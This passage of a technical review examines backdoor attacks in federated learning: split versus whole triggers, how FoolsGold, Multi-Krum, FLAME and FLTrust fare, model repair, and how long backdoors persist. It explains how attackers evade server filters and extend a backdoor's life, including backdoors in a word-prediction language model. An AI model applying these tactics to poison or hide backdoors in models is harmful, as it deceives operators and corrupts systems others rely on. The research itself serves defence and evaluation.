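FoolsGold's optional filter for indicative features could also affect these tests. Fung and colleagues used it to defeat Sybils that disguised their updates with noise. One Sybil in each pair added a random vector to its update and the other subtracted it, so the updates looked different but their sum was unchanged. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all parameters and failed when it compared fewer than about 10% of them. At 1%, accuracy on the ordinary task began to fall because honest clients' updates looked alike.

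Splitting a trigger disguises the attackers differently, because they differ in parameters that the backdoor needs. The filter might still help on MNIST. The bars are in a normally black corner of the image, so in a one-layer model like Fung and colleagues', the filter would initially ignore the parameters attached to that corner, discarding the part in which the attackers differ and leaving the part they share. Once the backdoor had made those parameters large, however, the filter might start to count them.

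### Uneven data can hide the attackers

Xie and colleagues found FoolsGold easier to beat on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet when the clients' data were more uneven. The data distribution had little effect on the attack when there was no defence. They reason that a poisoned update is better hidden when honest updates already vary a lot.

This seems to conflict with the design of FoolsGold, which relies on honest clients having different data. Uneven data make honest clients less alike, which protects them from being mistaken for attackers, but they also make attackers less alike if the attackers train on ordinary images too. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 59 of every 64 images in a malicious batch were ordinary ones from that client's own mix of classes, which lengthens $d$ for the attackers in the model above. The test by Jebreel and colleagues in which FoolsGold weakened on moderately uneven CIFAR-10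 data is consistent with this, although those attackers flipped labels and used no trigger.

Fung and colleagues' main experiments mostly avoid this problem because their Sybils trained largely or entirely on poisoned data. A backdoor attacker who also trains on ordinary images is likely to be harder to tell from honest clients.

### Scaled updates keep their direction

Scaling changes an update's length but not its direction, so it does not affect the similarities that FoolsGold computes. Reducing a scaled update's weight also offers limited protection. If FoolsGold gave an update scaled by 100 a weight of 0.26, the update would still count 26 times as much as the unscaled update at full weight.

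*Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) tested model replacement against several defences. Against FoolsGold, the attack had a success rate above 90% on MNIST and above 97% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in the same format. This is expected for a lone scaled update.

The single-shot version of the distributed attack, which combines scaling with splitting, is the one Xie and colleagues did not run against FoolsGold. Its attackers submit in different rounds, so a server that compared only the clients in a given round would find no match for any scaled update.

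### Sampling and secure aggregation leave little to compare

If 4 of 100 clients are malicious and 10 clients are drawn at random each round, only about 5% of rounds include two or more attackers. About six in seven rounds with an attacker have exactly one, so FoolsGold has no other malicious client to compare it with.

Fung and colleagues' algorithm leaves implementers to decide whether the server compares each client with the stored histories of absent clients. Those histories would be short, because a client sampled in a tenth of rounds contributes about ten updates in 100 rounds. Clients in the original MNIST experiments took part in 3,000 iterations.

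Stored histories could also help the attackers. If the server has kept them since training began, the history of a client that turns malicious late also includes honest updates. In Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the attack started at round 200, by which time a client sampled at the ordinary rate would have taken part about 20 times. Its honest updates would stay in the sum and partly mask the change of direction.

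Random sampling of clients also weakens the attack. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, call it unrealistic to fix the number of malicious clients in each round, because the server does not know which clients are malicious. When they drew clients at random, the distributed attack failed on Tiny-ImageNet even under plain averaging. According to Lian and colleagues, 4 of 20 clients in that study were malicious, a high proportion. Fang and Chen were promoting a rival attack, F3BA, which succeeded in the same setting, so they had little reason to tune the distributed attack. Still, their result shows that a defence can appear to stop a distributed backdoor that would have failed anyway, so a test of FoolsGold under random sampling needs an undefended run for comparison.

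With secure aggregation, the server cannot see individual updates to compare them. This protects attackers equally whether they share a whole trigger or split one, so it gives no extra advantage to splitting the trigger.

### Later split-trigger attacks

Lian and colleagues list five later split-trigger studies that included FoolsGold among their defences. The most informative is the graph attack by Xu and colleagues, who had predicted that FoolsGold would struggle with graphs, where the attackers' trigger pieces have no common position to align the updates. Two of the five clients in their test were malicious.

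FoolsGold gave both distributed attackers a weight of 1.00 and the three honest clients about 0.8 each, so it penalised the honest clients more than the colluding ones. This raised the attackers' share of the total weight from 40% under plain averaging to about 45%.

FoolsGold did worse against the single attacker, giving it a weight of 1 and all four honest clients a weight of 0, so only the attacker's update changed the shared model. Xu and colleagues report that the single attacker could achieve a higher success rate under FoolsGold, although accuracy on ordinary graphs fell. FoolsGold's rescaling step can reduce the honest clients' weights to 0. If the honest clients have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and the attacker has a similarity of 0.3 to everyone, the honest clients each start with a score of 0.1 and the attacker with 0.7. Dividing by 0.7 gives the honest clients about 0.14,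 which is below the cut-off of 0.38, so their weights become 0.

On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold found most of the colluding clients but did not reduce their influence enough. Here, it mistook the honest clients for Sybils, and the lone attacker with the whole trigger benefited most. This result may not hold in larger systems, because with only five clients, one unusually similar group can dominate the outcome. It does show that an attacker can get past FoolsGold without splitting the trigger.

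The other four studies are more difficult to use. Lian and colleagues' coding gives these attacker counts:

| Attack | Malicious clients | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Graph attack | 2 of 5 | All clients in every round |
| SSRDBA (overlapping pieces) | 7 of 30 on Fashion-MNIST, 9 of 40 on CIFAR-10 | All clients in every round |
| SATA (clients also learn others' pieces) | 5 of 50 | 10 drawn at random |
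| DynamicTriggers (trigger generated for each image) | Number not reported, ratio of 1 malicious to 100 honest | Not reported |
| Density-adaptive attack | Unclear | 120 clients, 6 drawn |

Lian and colleagues report that these four studies tested FoolsGold, but they do not give success rates under it and warn that a listed test does not show whether the defence worked. Without those rates and a baseline with the same attackers, the studies add little evidence that splitting evades FoolsGold.

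The set-ups also differ in how much information FoolsGold had for comparing clients. In SSRDBA's two smaller settings, every client took part in every round, so the server had complete histories. The study compared its 7 or 9 attackers with 12 or 16 using the original method, so the number of malicious clients under the defence differed between methods. It also gives the share of poisoned data as 50% in one place and 10% in another. With SATA's numbers, about 69% of rounds include at least one attacker, but only about 26% include two or more. SATA's clients sometimes train on other clients' trigger pieces, which should make their updates more alike.

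The remaining two descriptions are too incomplete or inconsistent for anyone to reproduce the tests. If DynamicTriggers assigns each of its four trigger parts to a separate client, its 1-to-100 ratio of malicious to honest clients implies at least 400 honest clients, but the paper gives no totals. The density-adaptive study draws six clients per round and caps the malicious share at 5%, which is 0.3 of a client.

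### Where FoolsGold held

*Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* also tested the distributed attack. On MNIST, every defence stopped it, including FoolsGold, but on Fashion-MNIST its success rate against FoolsGold was above 97%.

The MNIST result contradicts the 91.55% that Xie and colleagues measured under the same defence. It would be stronger evidence for FoolsGold if another defence had failed, because an attack that every defence stops may be too weak. Lian and colleagues found that unscaled split triggers often failed to implant a backdoor in small convolutional networks on MNIST even without a defence. The Fashion-MNIST result is more informative, because an attack that succeeds against a defence is clearly strong enough to test it.

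*Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* also proposes its own defence, which reduced the distributed attack's success rate on Fashion-MNIST to 0.7%. There was therefore less incentive to adapt FoolsGold to the task, for instance by tuning the confidence parameter or switching on the filter for indicative features. Fung and colleagues' tests have the opposite bias, because the team invented FoolsGold and designed the tests around clients with very different data.

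## A controlled comparison of adding attackers and splitting the trigger

Lian and colleagues coded nineteen attack studies and found none that tested the same attackers both with the whole trigger each and with one piece each. They therefore made that comparison in November 2026, in 875 federated training runs. They found that most of the distributed attack's advantage comes from its extra attackers, and that the effect of splitting the trigger depends on where the pieces sit in the image and how long the attackers train.

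Earlier researchers usually controlled for the number of trigger pixels in the training data. *Beyond Traditional Threats*, which gave 14 clients different combinations of four bars, shows why this is not enough. On MNIST, each client poisoned 3 images per batch with an average of two bars. In the ordinary distributed attack, each of four clients poisoned 21 images per batch with one bar. Every client attacked once, so the total number of bars per batch, summed over clients, was the same in both attacks ($3 \times 2 \times 14 = 21 \times 1 \times 4 = 84$). But the server received 14 scaled updates in the first attack and only four in the second. The paper's appendix adds two controls that spread single bars over 14 updates, sent by either 4 or 14 clients. These equalise the number of updates, but no client in any of the attacks trains on the whole trigger, so the comparison cannot show what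 splitting contributes.

### Four attacks on the same clients

In each of Lian and colleagues' runs, 100 clients hold uneven mixes of classes, and the server samples ten per round and averages their updates. Training starts from a model that honest clients have already trained. The attacker can use up to four particular clients, in one of four ways:

| Attack | Malicious clients | Trigger on each poisoned image |
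|---|---|---|
| Single attacker | 1 | All four bars |
| Whole-trigger group | 4 | All four bars |
| Split group | 4 | One bar, different for each client |
| Overlap group | 4 | Two bars, shared so that any three clients cover all four |

The whole-trigger group is the baseline that the nineteen coded studies lacked, with the same attackers as the split group. Its advantage over the single attacker measures the effect of adding attackers, and its difference from the split group measures the effect of splitting the trigger.

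The researchers paired the runs by giving all four attacks the same clients, the same division of data and the same sequence of sampled clients for each random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in a run). A difference between two attacks therefore can't come from the server happening to draw one attacker more often.

The trigger copies the compact pattern of Xie and colleagues, four short white bars close together in the top left corner of the image. Malicious clients poison 20 of every 64 images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 5 of every 64 on CIFAR-10, and they do not scale their updates. Under random participation, the attack lasts 200 rounds, and the four malicious clients should send about 80 updates in total. Under forced participation, all four take part in each of 20 rounds, which also gives 80 updates. The main experiment trains a small convolutional network and a fully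 connected network on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10.

All the triggers are small image patches, so the results may not apply to graphs, loan records or text. Each setting also has only five seeds. Even if the same attack does better on all five, a two-sided sign test gives $p = 2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Lian and colleagues report the range across seeds and how many seeds give the same ordering, instead of claiming significance. The evidence is stronger where the same attack does better in many settings, although the settings are not fully independent.

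### Matching by updates and by pixels

The three groups of four clients send the same number of malicious updates, trained on the same number of poisoned images, and the server gives those updates the same total weight. However, they put different numbers of trigger pixels on their images. On MNIST, each client in the whole-trigger group puts 16 white pixels on each of 20 images, or 320 per batch, while each client in the split group puts 4 on each, or 80 per batch.

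To match by pixels, Lian and colleagues also ran a version of the whole-trigger group that poisons a quarter as many images. On MNIST, that means 5 images with 16 pixels each, which is again 80 pixels. A quarter of the 5 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 batch is not a whole number, so the pixel counts there match only to within 4% over a run. No comparison can match both the number of poisoned images and the number of poisoned pixels, because a client with only one bar changes fewer pixels in each image it poisons.

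Update matching is probably closer to the practical question, because poisoned images take the place of ordinary ones that keep the model accurate. White pixels in the attacker's own training data have no such drawback.

### What the extra attackers add

These are the average success rates of the whole trigger at the end of the 200-round attack, under random participation and without a defence:

| Dataset and network | Single attacker | Whole-trigger group | Split group | Overlap group |
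|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 41.5% | 92.0% | 36.0% | 78.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 29.9% | 94.4% | 40.6% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% | 87.0% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% | 81.1% | 75.4% | 82.4% |

Four attackers who each used the whole trigger had a higher success rate than one attacker in every seed of every row, with average gains of 13 to 65 points. Splitting the trigger among the four attackers changed the success rate by less than 6 points in either direction, except on the two small convolutional networks.

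Forced participation gave a similar pattern, with smaller differences. On CIFAR-10, the whole-trigger group led the single attacker by 18 to 20 points, down from about 35 under random participation, because the single attacker did better when its updates arrived in consecutive rounds. On ResNet-18, the single attacker's success rate was 74.0%, up from 51.5%. The split group was within a point of the whole-trigger group on both CIFAR-10 networks.

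Lian and colleagues report gains of 7.5 to 83.4 points from adding attackers, with a gain in every seed of all 30 combinations they count. These combinations include measurements made after 100 further honest rounds and a few supplementary experiments. The 83.4-point gain comes from a supplementary experiment that compares 14 attackers with one. In the main experiment, with four attackers, the largest average gain was 64.6 points. The smallest, 7.5, was on the fully connected MNIST network under forced participation, where the single attacker already reached about 92%.

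The 30 combinations leave out the experiment closest to the single-shot attack of Xie and colleagues. In this partial replication on CIFAR-10, attackers submitted scaled updates one after another in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and every version of the attack had a success rate of 90% to 98% after the last submission. On average, the whole-trigger group's success rate was only 4 points higher than that of a single attacker that submitted once, and the single attacker did better in at least one of the four usable seeds. A scaled update nearly replaces the shared model, so one is enough for a high success rate immediately afterwards. The differences between the attacks became much larger after the attackers stopped.

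This replication also included a single attacker that submitted four scaled updates. Immediately after its last update, it was 3.5 points ahead of the four whole-trigger attackers, and it led in every seed. The result may therefore depend on the number of malicious updates rather than the number of identities that send them. The unscaled experiments can't separate the two, because a group of four sends four times as many updates as one client.

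The size of the attacker effect is also less certain than its direction. Lian and colleagues tuned how long malicious clients train locally for the whole-trigger group and did not retune it for the single attacker, so a better-tuned single attacker might narrow the gap. They also tried a single attacker based on Neurotoxin, which puts a backdoor in parameters that honest clients change little. It did worse than the plain single attacker, by 8.3 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but they say their adaptation may be weaker than the original.

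### Why the split sometimes failed

The split group's poor results on the small convolutional networks come mostly from the number of passes malicious clients make over their data each round. The researchers tried two, four and six passes on a separate calibration seed and chose the smallest number at which the whole-trigger group reached 90% success, which was two for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the group never reached 90%, so the researchers used six passes, which gave 83.8%.

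At two passes, the split often failed to plant a backdoor. Its average on MNIST was 36.0%, with a standard deviation of 49 points, because the attack worked almost perfectly in some seeds and hardly at all in others. When the researchers reran both groups with four passes, the gap on Fashion-MNIST disappeared. On MNIST, the split group trailed by 11.2 points on average and by almost 70 in the worst seed. At six passes, the split group was ahead by about one point on Fashion-MNIST and nearly two on MNIST, though not in every seed.

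Much of the failure therefore reflects tuning that favoured the whole trigger. Splitting still has a disadvantage, because attackers who each hold one bar have to train longer to get the same result. An attacker with full control of its clients can easily train them for longer, but one that can only tamper with their data can't.

The result also depends on how the two groups are matched. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split group was 0.6 points behind the whole-trigger group when they were matched by updates, but 5.8 points ahead, and ahead in every seed, when they were matched by pixels. The split group's result is the same in both comparisons. The gap changed because the whole-trigger group did 6.4 points worse when it poisoned a quarter as many images. An experimenter who matched only pixels, as earlier work did, would conclude that splitting the trigger helps, even with the number of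 attackers held equal.

Overlapping bars removed most of the disadvantage of splitting the trigger. The overlap group did about as well as the whole-trigger group on both CIFAR-10 networks with half as many trigger pixels, and it largely avoided the failures on the small convolutional networks, even at two passes. This is probably because two bars on an image give the network a stronger signal to learn than one. The usual argument for overlap is that it protects against some clients not being selected, but that can hardly explain the result here, since a client with a 10% chance of selection each round is almost certain to take part at least once in 200 rounds.

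Lian and colleagues also tested the idea behind *Beyond Traditional Threats* by giving each of 14 clients a different combination of bars. At the end of the attack, this group was ahead of 14 clients with the whole trigger by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and by 0.2 points on Fashion-MNIST with the convolutional network. Going from one whole-trigger attacker to 14 added 48.7 and 74.5 points, respectively. The combinations helped in every seed, but far less than the additional clients did.

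### What the model learns from the pieces

Xie and colleagues presented the distributed attack as a way to assemble a whole trigger that no client had trained on. The model might learn to recognise the combination, or it might learn four separate triggers that happen to work together. To find out which, Lian and colleagues tested every model on all 15 non-empty combinations of the four bars.

They say that a model needs every piece if the whole trigger reaches at least 80% success while no incomplete combination gets above 20%:

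$$\mathrm{ASR}(\{1,2,3,4\}) \ge 0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{S \subsetneq \{1,2,3,4\}} \mathrm{ASR}(S) \le 0.2$$

At the other extreme, a single bar may reach 80% on its own. Models between these extremes respond to some incomplete combinations but to no single bar that strongly. Each row of the table below covers 60 models, measured at the end of the attack under random and forced participation:

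| Attackers trained on | Needs every piece | In between | One piece is enough | Whole trigger below 80% | Best piece relative to whole trigger (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger | 0 | 57 | 0 | 3 | 19% |
| One piece each | 0 | 24 | 19 | 17 | 86% |
| Overlapping pieces | 0 | 51 | 5 | 4 | 62% |

(The medians leave out models on which the whole trigger succeeded less than half the time.)

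The split group's models learned several triggers that each worked to some degree. Their best single bar typically achieved 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, and adding the other three bars raised the success rate by a median of 13 points. In models trained on the whole trigger, the other three bars added 76 points.

The 86% is for the best of the four bars, and the others may do much worse. It is therefore compatible with the report by Xie and colleagues that the whole trigger can succeed while some of its pieces are weak. It fits less well with their heat maps, in which no single bar changed the model's classification of a digit. The maps are from round 16, only six rounds after the attack on MNIST began. In their curves, the whole trigger started to work before the single bars did, so the maps may show a backdoor that was still developing.

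None of the 180 models needed every piece of the trigger. Even the 57 models in the middle column, which were trained on the whole trigger, responded to at least one incomplete version of it more than 20% of the time. Networks apparently do not learn a small patch as an all-or-nothing pattern, however the attackers train them.

Testing only the whole trigger doesn't fully measure a split-trigger backdoor. After a split attack on CIFAR-10, a single six-pixel bar may work almost as well as the full 24-pixel pattern, so an attacker can mark its inputs with the bar alone.

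### Where the pieces sit

The main experiment used only the compact layout, in which the bars are two or three pixels apart. Lian and colleagues then moved the same four bars to the four corners of the image and repeated the comparison. This table shows, in percentage points, the split group's lead over the update-matched whole-trigger group at the end of the attack. GTSRB is a set of photographs of German traffic signs.

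| Dataset and network | Compact | Corners |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.6 | +7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −5.7 | +5.8 |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −1.2 | +6.8 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | −1.2 | +1.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MNIST, convolutional, two passes | −56.1 | −63.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional, two passes | −53.8 | −62.9 |

With the bars at the corners, the split group beat the whole-trigger group in every seed on the first four rows. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, moving the bars from the compact layout to the corners hardly changed the whole-trigger group's success rate (87.0% to 85.7%) but raised the split group's from 86.4% to 92.7%. The gain therefore comes from a stronger split attack, and it grew further once the attackers had stopped. On Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-18, every attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, which left almost no room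 for a difference. The researchers did not retest the corners on the small convolutional networks with more passes, so the large losses in the last two rows may again come from too little local training.

The layout results are exploratory because the researchers added these tests after seeing the main results. The same is true of all the supplementary experiments, which make up 365 of the 875 runs. The researchers wrote a protocol for the supplementary runs, but they already knew which questions the main experiment had left open. Moving the bars to the corners also changes both the distance between the bars and their distance from the edge of the image, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

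The corner result contradicts the finding of Xie and colleagues, whose corner pieces did badly on all three image datasets. They attributed this to the distance between the pieces. That explanation assumes the network has to recognise the whole trigger, and the piece-level results suggest that it does not. If each piece works more or less on its own, distance alone should not stop the attack.

The disagreement more likely comes from how the pieces enter the model. Xie and colleagues tested the corners with their single-shot attack, in which the first client's bar has to survive three more near-replacements of the shared model, each trained on a different bar. Training on a nearby bar may refresh what the network learned about the earlier one more than training on a bar in the opposite corner does. In the corner tests by Lian and colleagues, the server averaged about 80 unscaled updates over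 200 rounds, and each bar returned many times. This explanation is a hypothesis. Running the corner layout with scaled updates would test it, but Lian and colleagues did not do so.

The two studies also used different learning rates. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues trained malicious clients at a rate of 0.05 and honest clients at 0.1, while Lian and colleagues used 0.01 for both. The number of local passes and the share of poisoned images can't explain the disagreement, because both studies used six passes and 5 poisoned images in 64 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, both found that the corners did badly, though Lian and colleagues' clients made only two passes.

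Liu and colleagues found that the gap between trigger pieces had little effect on the success of their decentralised version of the attack. They varied the gap only for the split attack, so they did not test whether splitting became more or less useful as the pieces moved apart. The effect of the layout probably depends on how malicious updates reach the model, so a result from one schedule may not hold for another.

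### Filters on the server

Lian and colleagues also tested whether split updates are harder for a server to filter out. They used the compact layout, random participation and four defences: Multi-Krum, FLAME, FLTrust and clipping with noise, which rejects no updates. FLAME groups updates into clusters, rejects the outlying ones, then clips the rest and adds noise. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small clean dataset of its own. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the results at the end of the attack were:

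| Defence | Success, whole-trigger group | Success, split group | Malicious updates accepted, whole-trigger group | Malicious updates accepted, split group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 86.4% | All | All |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Clipping with noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | All | All |

All three filters accepted split updates slightly less often than whole-trigger ones, and the split attack had a lower success rate under every defence. We would expect the opposite if splitting made the attackers stealthier. Overlapping pieces did somewhat better than separate ones but did not beat the whole trigger.

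Xie and colleagues had found the distributed attack more effective than a single attacker against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Both findings can be true, because Xie and colleagues compared four attackers with one. Four attackers each using the whole trigger might have done even better.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust kept the success rate of every attack below 3%. FLAME accepted split updates a little more often than whole-trigger ones on these datasets (23.1% against 19.6% on MNIST), so acceptance did not follow a uniform pattern. These success rates are weak evidence about the effect of splitting, because the split attack often failed on the same small networks without any defence.

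The researchers did not test the corner layout, in which splitting helps most, against any of these filters, so the conclusion that splitting doesn't evade filters applies only to the compact layout. None of the 875 runs included FoolsGold. The researchers have released their code, so adding FoolsGold to the same runs would directly test the claim that splitting evades it.

The CIFAR-10 figures come from a second set of runs. In the first version of the code, the defences also processed the batch-normalisation statistics, the running averages that a network stores alongside its trained parameters. This broke the runs, and 20 that used FLAME stopped after six to eight rounds. Lian and colleagues fixed the code and repeated all the CIFAR-10 defence runs. The fix raised the share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted from about 26% to about 60%. An implementation detail that many papers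 never mention can change a defence's measured behaviour far more than splitting the trigger does.

### Repairing the model afterwards

A server can also try to remove an existing backdoor from a model. If a split-trained model contains several working triggers, a repair that removes only the whole trigger might leave one of the pieces active. To test this, Lian and colleagues retrained the whole-trigger and split groups on CIFAR-10 and applied three repairs, each using the same 100 clean images.

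Fine-tuning trains the model further on the clean images. Fine-pruning first removes parts of the network that clean images barely activate, then fine-tunes the rest. Neither had much effect on the backdoor, and each lowered clean accuracy by about five points.

Neural Cleanse works by reverse engineering. The server searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the target label to almost any image, adds this pattern to clean images, and retrains the model to give those images their correct labels. The search found such a pattern in all 30 models. With ResNet-18, the repair had these effects on the backdoor:

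| Layout and attack | Whole trigger before | Whole trigger after | Best single piece after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, whole-trigger group | 87.0% | 20.9% | 1.3% |
| Compact, split group | 86.4% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| Corners, whole-trigger group | 85.7% | 35.4% | 4.0% |
| Corners, split group | 92.7% | 58.4% | 11.2% |

In the compact layout, Neural Cleanse worked slightly better against the split trigger than against the whole one. With the bars at the corners, the split backdoor's success rate after the repair was 23 points higher than the whole-trigger backdoor's, and it was higher in every seed, by 13 to 48 points. It was only 7 points higher before the repair, so most of the gap arose because the repair weakened the split backdoor less. Moving the bars to the corners also made the whole-trigger backdoor harder to remove. Lian and colleagues do not know why the repair works less well when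 the pieces are at the corners.

The repair never removed the whole trigger while leaving a working piece, which had been the concern. No model had both a whole-trigger success rate below 20% and a single piece at 50% or more. On VGG-11 in the compact layout, however, the split group's best single piece averaged 23.3% after the repair, slightly above the whole trigger's 19.0%, so the success rates of single pieces do not always fall further than that of the whole trigger.

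After the repair at the corners, the whole trigger still worked 58.4% of the time, but the best single piece worked only 11.2%. Before the repair, one bar alone had been nearly enough for many split-trained models. Afterwards, the surviving backdoor depended mostly on several bars together, so a server that tested the repaired model only with single pieces would have found it almost clean.

These tests used one configuration of each method and only 100 clean images, and Neural Cleanse reduced clean accuracy by 5 to 10 points. A server with more clean data could probably remove more of the backdoor while losing less clean accuracy, which might also narrow the difference between the two layouts.

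## How long backdoors last after the attackers stop

To measure persistence, Lian and colleagues count from the last round $T$ in which the server includes a malicious update. After $t$ further rounds with only honest clients, it is

$$\mathrm{ASR}\text{-}t = \mathrm{ASR}(G_{T+t})$$

and they ask researchers to report clean accuracy for the same round. Other papers give a lifespan instead, the number of rounds for which the success rate stays above a threshold such as 50%.

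A backdoor's persistence matters more when the attacker can take part less often. An attacker that controls one of 100 clients, with ten drawn per round, takes part about every ten rounds and can renew a fading backdoor. If it instead controls one of ten million phones and 1,000 are drawn per round, it takes part about once in 10,000 rounds, so a backdoor that lasts 100 rounds is present about 1% of the time.

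Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works for even one round, because a security hole is dangerous even if someone patches it later. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) judge attacks more strictly, by how long the backdoor lasts, because production systems keep training and a backdoor may disappear before the operator deploys the model. The server can also retrain on trusted devices as a defence.

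### Why honest training erases a backdoor

A neural network that learns one task and then trains only on another tends to lose the first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Bagdasaryan and colleagues think backdoors fade in much the same way. The shared model learns its ordinary task in every round but the backdoor only when an attacker takes part. After the attacker leaves, no further training reinforces the backdoor, and updates from honest participants keep changing the parameters that hold it.

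Honest clients can erase a backdoor without ever seeing its trigger. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a single parameter that the attacker has raised. In each later round, honest clients may lower it again for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, so the backdoor becomes less likely to survive as the rounds go on.

If this is right, a trigger should last longer in a part of the input that the ordinary task ignores. Xie and colleagues found this on the loan data, where a trigger on unimportant features still had a success rate of 85.72% twenty rounds after the attack, while one on important features had 0%. On MNIST, after 40 rounds, a trigger in the top left corner had a success rate of 91.57%, while one in the centre, where the digit is, had 1.45%. (The paper labels the MNIST figures as the model's main accuracy, but in context they must be attack success rates.) The central trigger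 was also harder to plant, so not all of that gap is due to fading.

Two backdoors with the same success rate right after an attack can last for different lengths of time, because the success rate depends only on which label scores highest, not on the size of its lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true label normally leads the target label by 1 point and the trigger adds 4 points to the target's score. If honest training removes 5% of the trigger's effect per round, the backdoor fails after about 27 rounds. A trigger that adds only 2 points also works perfectly at the start but fails after about 14. The same effect may explain why scaling factors above 40 barely raised the initial success rate but still improved persistence in Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

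Some honest clients' data directly conflict with the backdoor. In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) planted a backdoor at round 3,000 that made a CIFAR-10 model label cars in front of striped walls as birds. Removing cars from the honest clients' data made the backdoor last much longer, while removing birds made it fade sooner. Removing other classes made very little difference.

Suppose attackers train a model to label cars in front of a striped wall as birds. *Chameleon* calls honest clients' images of cars interferers, because an ordinary car looks much like a car in front of a striped wall, and training on it with the label "car" undoes the backdoor. It calls their images of birds facilitators, because examples with the target label help to keep the backdoor in the model. The distinction is less useful for pixel triggers like the four bars, which attackers add to images of many classes,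 so honest images of almost any class could interfere.

The backdoor also became less accurate on average and faded sooner as Dai and Li increased the share of poisoned images in the attacker's batches. They think a model trained only on poisoned images overfits and does not learn to tell them from ordinary cars.

### Decay after a single update

The backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted with one scaled update started at almost 100% accuracy but faded at different rates. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor triggered by cars in front of striped walls lasted longer than the one triggered by green cars, possibly because green cars are closer to the images in honest clients' data.

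In word prediction, the model forgot a backdoor sooner if its trigger was a common phrase or its target was a rare word. The backdoor that completed "like driving" with "Jeep" had both weaknesses, yet it remained effective for more than 20 rounds. Common phrases probably appear in honest clients' text, followed by other words. An unusual phrase with a common ending gives the network a distinctive signal to overfit, and little of the honest clients' data conflicts with it.

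The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 backdoors dropped soon after the attack, then rose again without further malicious updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate, which leads to a backdoored model close to the current shared one. Most models immediately around the attacker's lack the backdoor. Honest clients train at a higher rate, so their updates first move the shared model away from the attacker's, but later training often brings it back to a model with the backdoor. Xie and colleagues saw the same dip and slow recovery with their single attacker on CIFAR-10.

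The attacker's choice of learning rate is therefore a trade-off. A higher rate avoids the dip but may produce a model that looks abnormal to the server. A low rate generally made the backdoor last longer despite the dip. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, a standard way to reduce forgetting by penalising changes to parameters that matter for an earlier task, but it did not help.

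Lifespan is also ambiguous when a backdoor's accuracy dips below the threshold and then recovers. Zhang and colleagues describe lifespan in words as the first round in which accuracy falls below the threshold, but their formula gives the last round in which accuracy is above it. If accuracy dips below a 50% threshold after five rounds, then recovers and stays above it until round 80, the lifespan is about 5 by the description and 80 by the formula. Dai and Li use the formula's definition.

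The accuracy of the word-prediction backdoors did not dip. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, make up 94% of that model's parameters, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own text. When the trigger sentence is rare, honest clients seldom change the relevant embeddings.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the round in which it is planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the word model for 10,000 rounds and planted one backdoor, "pasta from Astoria is delicious", in different rounds. Backdoors from the earliest rounds, when the honest clients' combined update was still large, faded quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. An attacker cannot choose its round, but most of a long training run may suit an attack. The experiment tested only one sentence, and backdoors planted in later rounds may not last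 as long if honest clients' data contradict the trigger.

### Whether a split trigger lasts longer

The claim that distributed backdoors last longer is based on single-shot experiments by Xie and colleagues. On MNIST, the distributed attack still had an 89% success rate 50 rounds after the last malicious update, compared with 21% for the single attacker. The whole trigger also lasted longer than any of its pieces. But the distributed attackers had sent four scaled updates, while the single attacker had sent only one.

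The appendix test gave the single attacker as many updates as the group, and the results were mixed. The single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet when it poisoned a smaller share of each batch, but the distributed backdoor lasted longer when the single attacker trained each update on a quarter of its data. Using a quarter of the data cuts the training steps per update to about a quarter, which could weaken a backdoor whether or not the attackers split the trigger.

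Lian and colleagues repeated the single-shot attack on CIFAR-10, and the differences after 100 honest rounds were:

| Comparison | Average difference in success rate | Range across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Split group against one attacker sending one update | +8.5 points | +2.7 to +16.7 |
| Whole-trigger group against one attacker sending one update | +22.8 points | +17.0 to +32.9 |
| Whole-trigger group against one attacker sending four updates | +6.1 points | −2.8 to +12.1 |
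| Split group against whole-trigger group | −12.8 points | −21.9 to −0.3 |

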